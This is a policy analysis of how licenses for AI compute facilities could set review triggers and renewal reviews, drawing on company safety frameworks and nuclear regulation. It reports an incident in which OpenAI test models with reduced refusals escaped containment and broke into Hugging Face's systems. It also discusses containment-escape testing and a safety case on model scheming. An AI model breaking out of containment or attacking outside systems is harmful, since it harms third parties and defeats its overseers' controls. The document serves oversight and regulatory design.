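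The EU's AI Act treats training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

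An outsider with access to training records can check how many operations a training run used, but a fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as hardware improves. At the rates worked out earlier for a 100-megawatt site, H100s running in FP8 would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in less than two days, and Vera Rubin chips would take about half a day. If a facility license required a review whenever a training run passed that level, almost every serious run would trigger one.

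The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds duties that continue after a model's release. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the model's risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they must generally send an update at least every six months. The developer mostly decides whether its case has been undermined, but the six-month limit applies even if it sees no problem.

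### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines a fixed schedule with triggers. The company promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model used only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A slow determination therefore delays the deadline.

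One of Anthropic's thresholds resembles the growth calculation for a facility. The company would treat AI research as automated if it saw or expected the rate of progress to double, plausibly because of that automation, so that a year brought as much progress as two years did before. If training normally became 9 times more effective in a year, it would become 81 times more effective at the doubled rate. An outsider would find this threshold very hard to check, because doing so requires a baseline rate and a judgment about what caused the change.

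Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, though Google may skip it for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or much better performance, and Google believes the gain could undermine its case for accepting the risk. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous levels to give itself time to respond. If a model reaches one but Google judges it still far from dangerous, Google may move the threshold. A compute regulator could also set an early warning, for example by requiring notice at twice the approved capacity and a review at three times.

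OpenAI has tied its reviews to stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

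OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also contains capability thresholds. OpenAI had committed to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A model called Astra reached that level in 2026. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused some of its work and strengthened its safeguards before release. Anthropic has also activated part of its safety framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

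So capability triggers can change what a company does, but the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and decides what the result means. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report. Updating them is reasonable while the science is young, but a regulator could not rely on a trigger that the licensee can rewrite. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, also criticizes that policy for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Anthropic promises an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar.

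InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed common limits for AI models. Companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass one. The limits would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

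A developer can train a model at one site and run it at another, so a review trigger that applied only to the training site would miss the other sites that run the model. Licenses could instead require every operator to notify the regulator before hosting a model that its developer, or preferably an outside evaluator, had placed in the highest risk class.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. About a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that a combination of its models had carried it out during internal testing. One was more capable than any model OpenAI had released. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

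No hardware trigger would have caught this attack, which depended on the models' capabilities, their reduced refusals and failed containment. Running a model for a test takes far less computing than training it, so the models could have carried out the same attack from a facility operating well below its approved capacity, with old chips and no new customers.

A breach trigger might have missed the attack too, depending on the wording. The victim was another company, and a rule about intrusions into the licensed facility would not cover an attack that started there. A license should therefore cover both attacks on the facility and attacks from it, although the review would still come after the damage.

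OpenAI's strictest capability threshold would not have helped either. The company said the incident did not involve Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It had already been weighing Astra's risks, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both those risks and the incident as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards.

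A trigger based on the activity itself would have come closer. Laboratories registered to hold dangerous germs need separate approval for certain experiments, and a compute license could similarly require approval before anyone tests a model's hacking skills with its safeguards lowered. OpenAI has since concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access, and it now uses its strongest models to try to break out of the company's containment. Inspectors could check a cluster's outside connections much more easily than a model's abilities.

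Developers run such tests constantly, so a regulator could not approve them one by one. It could approve each type of test once, along with its containment, and require a new approval before the operator could loosen that containment. An operator might still describe a risky test as routine, and inspectors would have to read the test records to find out.

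## What should a renewal review of a compute facility cover?

A renewal review should examine what has changed since the last one: the chips, the software that controls them, the customers, the models, and the abilities of attackers. It can mostly accept what has stayed the same, such as the building and its power supply. Reactor renewal reviews under Part 54 focus instead on the parts that stay in place, because those are the ones that wear out unseen.

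A hypothetical facility has 200 megawatts for computing equipment and held 160,000 H100s when the regulator approved it. Three years later, the operator has replaced half of them with 31,700 Vera Rubin chips, which use the same 100 megawatts as the 80,000 H100s did.

| | At approval | At renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 160,000 | 111,700 |
| Power for computing | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Capacity in FP8 (10<sup>20</sup> operations per second) | 3.2 | 7.1 |
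| Capacity in FP16 (10<sup>20</sup> operations per second) | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Days for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, FP8 at 40 percent of peak | 91 | 41 |

Measured in FP8, the site has 2.25 times its approved capacity, so it never reached a trigger set at three times that capacity. The regulator therefore first reviews the new chips at the scheduled renewal.

### Chips, old and new

The reviewer would start with a list of serial numbers, purchase invoices and the chipmaker's own sales records. Nobody needs to inspect 111,700 chips, because a random sample will usually show whether many are missing:

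chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>

If 1 percent of a facility's 110,000 or so declared chips are missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. To look for chips that the operator never declared, the reviewer could compare the site's electricity use with what the declared equipment should draw. An operator could hide extra chips by running the declared ones below full load, so the reviewer would also need records of how busy the machines were.

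The retired chips matter as much as the new ones because anyone who reinstalled all 80,000 H100s at another site with 100 megawatts could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about six months. The operator should therefore document where each batch went with either the buyer's name and any export license or proof that the chips were destroyed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends "compute accounting", which means tracking how a company uses its computing power so that auditors can find undisclosed training runs. Gaps in the accounts could mean that the company does not understand its own activities or is trying to mislead the auditor. The proposal acknowledges that this accounting is technically difficult and that less thorough audits would have to rely on the company's own statements about its computing use.

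The next item is firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls each piece of hardware. The operator would list the versions in use, show that the chips accept only firmware signed by the maker, and give the date each vendor will stop issuing security fixes. An H100 that no longer receives fixes still computes as well as before, but the flaws that attackers keep finding in it stay unfixed. If support will end before the next renewal, the operator should say whether it will retire the chips, isolate them or pay for longer support.

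Old chips can make new ones less secure. Staff restart machines and update firmware through a separate management network, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a break-in there can spread across a whole cluster. The two halves of the example site probably share such a network, so a reviewer who looked only at the Vera Rubin chips could miss a way into them through the H100s.

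### Protection against theft

To assess the security of model weights, the reviewer would ask for the results of recent break-in tests by hired attackers, a record of every incident since the last review, and a list of the people and programs that can read the checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training so that the run can restart after a failure, and anyone who steals one has the model as it stood at that point.

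A certificate under an ordinary security standard would not be enough for a renewal review. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training sites. They cover checkpoints in too little detail and depend on monitoring tools that may not be able to handle the volume of traffic between accelerators. The foundation suggests starting from NIST's controls for high-impact federal systems and adding the controls that AI clusters need.

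Researchers at RAND have identified 38 ways to attack model weights and defined five security levels, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Level 5 is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and current best practice at AI companies does not reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a standard for that level in May, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and argue that such standards must be easy to update. A regulator could not fairly demand level 5 today, but it could raise the required level at each renewal.

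Raising the required security level would make it harder to approve a site only once. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built facility with strict partitions and hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. An operator might be unable to add all this to an old hall at a reasonable price. The regulator would then have to reopen the site license or bar the most valuable models from the building.

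### Customers, monitoring and models

To check the operator's customer screening, the reviewer would pick a sample of accounts and trace each one to the company that ultimately used the chips. Files on customers the operator turned away are useful too, because an operator that has refused nobody in three years may not be screening customers. The regulator could also send a tester to rent capacity under a false identity.

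Monitoring is easier to judge from a drill than from a description. The reviewer could stage a suspicious workload, time the response, and compare it with the alert logs. OpenAI's targets could serve as a benchmark. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Up to an hour could therefore pass before the activity stops. Although that is a short time in a training run, it is a long time for an AI agent to be breaking into another company.

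OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference computing it covers. If half the example site's power, 100 megawatts, went to inference monitored in the same way, about 17 of those megawatts would be used for monitoring. That should be visible in the site's chip-use records, so a reviewer could question an operator that claimed full monitoring but used almost no computing for it. Where the tenant does the monitoring, the landlord should at least show who can cut off a workload and how quickly.

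Finally, the reviewer would ask for a list of the large training runs since the last review and the hosted models in the highest risk class, with the developer's safety documents for each. The operator may know little about a tenant's models, so the license would have to require tenants to supply this information directly.

### Assumptions that expire

A compute facility's approval, like a reactor's, would rest on assumptions that can become false over time even if nobody modifies the equipment. The NRC's time-limited aging analyses cover only calculations tied to the length of the license. That scope would be too narrow for a compute facility, because the important assumptions can fail within a year.

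A better rule would require the operator to list these assumptions at approval and state the date or event that ends each one. At renewal, the operator would have the same three choices as a reactor owner.

| Assumption at approval | Show that it still holds | Redo it | Manage the risk instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a state could break in | Attackers hired this year, using current AI tools, fail | Set a higher security level | Move the most valuable weights elsewhere |
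| Training runs below 10<sup>27</sup> operations are safe | Recent models trained below that size lack dangerous abilities | Lower the threshold | Test models at much smaller sizes |
| Hosted models cannot carry out serious cyberattacks | Repeat the tests on the current models | Assess the new models from scratch | Restrict their tools and watch what they do |
| Isolation alone contains a model under test | The strongest current models try to escape and fail | Rebuild the isolation | Add monitoring and a fast stop |

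The second assumption can be redone with arithmetic. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor a each year, the equivalent threshold after t years is:

new threshold = old threshold / a<sup>t</sup>

The table applies Tadepalli's range of estimates to the example site, assuming all its chips can work on one run. At approval, the site needed 91 days to reach the threshold.

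| Algorithmic progress per year | Equivalent of 10<sup>27</sup> operations after three years | Time to reach it at renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 12 days |
| 2.5× | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.6 days |
| 7.5× | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 2 hours |

Even on the slowest estimate, a run that would have occupied the whole site for three months now takes less than two weeks. But the three thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100, so the regulator can't determine which number to write into the license by redoing the calculation. Testing the models themselves is probably better.

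An event between renewals can invalidate an assumption behind a license. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) alone to contain highly capable models. An approval that relied on isolation in June would have needed a new justification by August, no matter how many years it had left.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an assumption about a model that proved wrong in use. Employees had limited access to a model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. In the terms of the table, OpenAI redid the assessment and managed the risk.

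### Safety cases that stay current

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would suit a compute facility's renewal review because it links each conclusion to its evidence, so a reviewer can see which conclusions a change undermines. Nuclear power and other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades, but some have let them go out of date. Kelly (2008) called these neglected documents "safety case shelf-ware". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats the phrase and criticizes research on AI safety cases for leaving out upkeep over a system's life.

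Recent proposals try to keep safety evidence up to date as AI systems change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) would have developers compare each new version of a system with the last, using dated evidence that others can trace back to earlier versions. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) goes further and gives every piece of evidence an expiry date, a record of the exact configuration tested, and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part.

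At the example site, swapping half the chips would invalidate the capacity figure and the tests of the firmware and internal network, but the evidence about fences, guards and customer screening would stay valid until it expired. The method depends on somebody listing the dependencies correctly. If the operator forgot that the two halves share a management network, the review would skip the tests that were most needed. Srivastava, an independent researcher, says nobody has yet tested whether the method works in practice.

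A later reviewer can't identify what has changed without a clear account of what the first one approved. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) examines a published safety case that was unclear in this way. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, but the reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and safeguards, or which employees would use it.

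The reviewers also recommend that developers state how long a safety case stays valid, and why. The case they reviewed relied on the model lacking certain abilities, but they point out that the developer is working to add some of those abilities because they make a product more useful. They want the developer to specify what behavior would make the case invalid.

The review took six people about one day a week for three months, roughly 620 hours, with little help from the developer. If a compute facility's equipment review took 5,000 hours, half the earlier guess for a full review, checking eight such safety cases would take about as long. The regulator could not check every model's case this way at a site with dozens of tenants, so it would have to concentrate on the riskiest models and rely on reviews done elsewhere for the others.

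OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" for its frontier training runs, but its guidelines include several practices that a license could adopt, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A second person writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, and auditors get enough access to check the evidence. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected runs at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. OpenAI set these rules for itself and was still putting them into practice when it published them in September.

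Keeping a case current also depends on records. The NRC has proposed asking reactor owners for less detail in renewal applications and less recordkeeping after approval, according to Nuclear News. A compute regulator could not safely do the same, because a reviewer who examines only what has changed must compare the site with its previous file.

### Three depths of review

A regulator could ask for a full new application at every renewal, review only the changes, or rely on an independent audit. The NRC makes a similar distinction in its hearing rules, which usually allow 18 months for contested cases over new commercial reactors and 12 for renewals, according to the National Law Review. The staff hours below are guesses.

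| Depth | What the reviewer opens | Time and cost | Result at the 200 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full new application | Everything, including the building, power supply and emergency plans | Up to 18 months; 10,000 staff hours | Catches old errors, but spends much of its time on things that have not changed |
| Changes only | New and retired chips, whatever they connect to, and expired assumptions | 6 to 12 months; 5,000 staff hours | Catches the rise in capacity and the aging firmware, but accepts the old file on the building |
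| Independent audit | Whether the operator keeps its promises | Weeks to months; about $300,000 to over $1 million | Catches poor practice, but cannot decide whether 2.25 times the capacity is acceptable |

The audit costs come from *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describes four levels of assurance and calls its estimates very uncertain. At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system and takes much of what the company says on trust. The second level costs $1 million or more and adds internal documents, interviews and repeated tests, but the auditor still assumes the company is not deliberately deceiving them. The top two levels involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. The paper rates the third level as very difficult at present and the fourth as infeasible.

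These costs are small for a large site. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the example facility's computing equipment would use about $88 million of electricity a year, so a $1 million audit would equal about 1 percent of that cost. The shortage of qualified auditors is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the price.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Management and security would be reviewed every year or half-year, events such as a major training run would prompt an extra review, and settings that change daily would be monitored automatically. An audit certificate would stop being valid when something important changed. For a compute license, this suggests a review of only what has changed every three years, an audit in each year between, and a full new application when the site license runs out. An audit should not replace the renewal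 decision, because someone with public authority has to decide how much capacity is acceptable.

### Old mistakes

The first objection to reviewing only what has changed is that old errors carry over. If the regulator misjudged the building's security at the start, the list of changes would not reveal the mistake. Dugway Proving Ground's faulty method survived several registration renewals this way.

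Reopening part of the old file at each review would help. If the regulator divided the file into five parts and re-examined one at each three-year review, it would cover all five in 15 years, within a twenty-year site license. If it instead picked a part at random each time, the operator could never predict the choice, but any given part would have a 26 percent chance of going unexamined in all six reviews during the license. Drawing the parts in random order without repeats would cover everything and keep the choice mostly unpredictable.

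This is still slow, because an error in the last part drawn would remain for 15 years. The regulator therefore also needs the power to reopen any part as soon as it has evidence of a mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that components can each pass a test and still be unsafe in combination, so a changes-only review has to include everything the new equipment interacts with.

### What investors could lose

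The opposite objection is that nobody will finance a data center if every renewal reopens every issue. This is a serious worry, because three-year terms carry an 11 percent chance of a refusal over a twenty-year loan, as calculated earlier. But lenders also care how much a refusal would cost.

If the regulator distrusted the growth at the example site and limited it to the computing capacity first approved, the operator could switch off every H100 and match that capacity with 18,100 of its Vera Rubin chips, using 57 megawatts. The operator would lose the return on everything it had added, and the remaining computing would probably sell for less than it did three years earlier. A lender who had counted only on the original capacity would still have a working site as security.

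Dividing the burden of proof between the operator and the regulator would partly meet both objections. The operator would have to justify whatever had changed and every assumption that had expired. For everything else, the regulator would have to show why the old approval was wrong, much as the NRC must under its backfit rule. Investors would then know before they lent which questions could come up at renewal, and old mistakes could still be corrected if anyone had evidence of them.

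The rule would not protect an operator whose site turned out to be unsafe at any size. If a review found that model weights were open to theft, the site could be closed, though perhaps only until the operator fixed the problem. Work on renewing the license of the Yankee Rowe reactor led to its permanent closure. Lenders would have to charge more for that risk or insist on better security before they lent.
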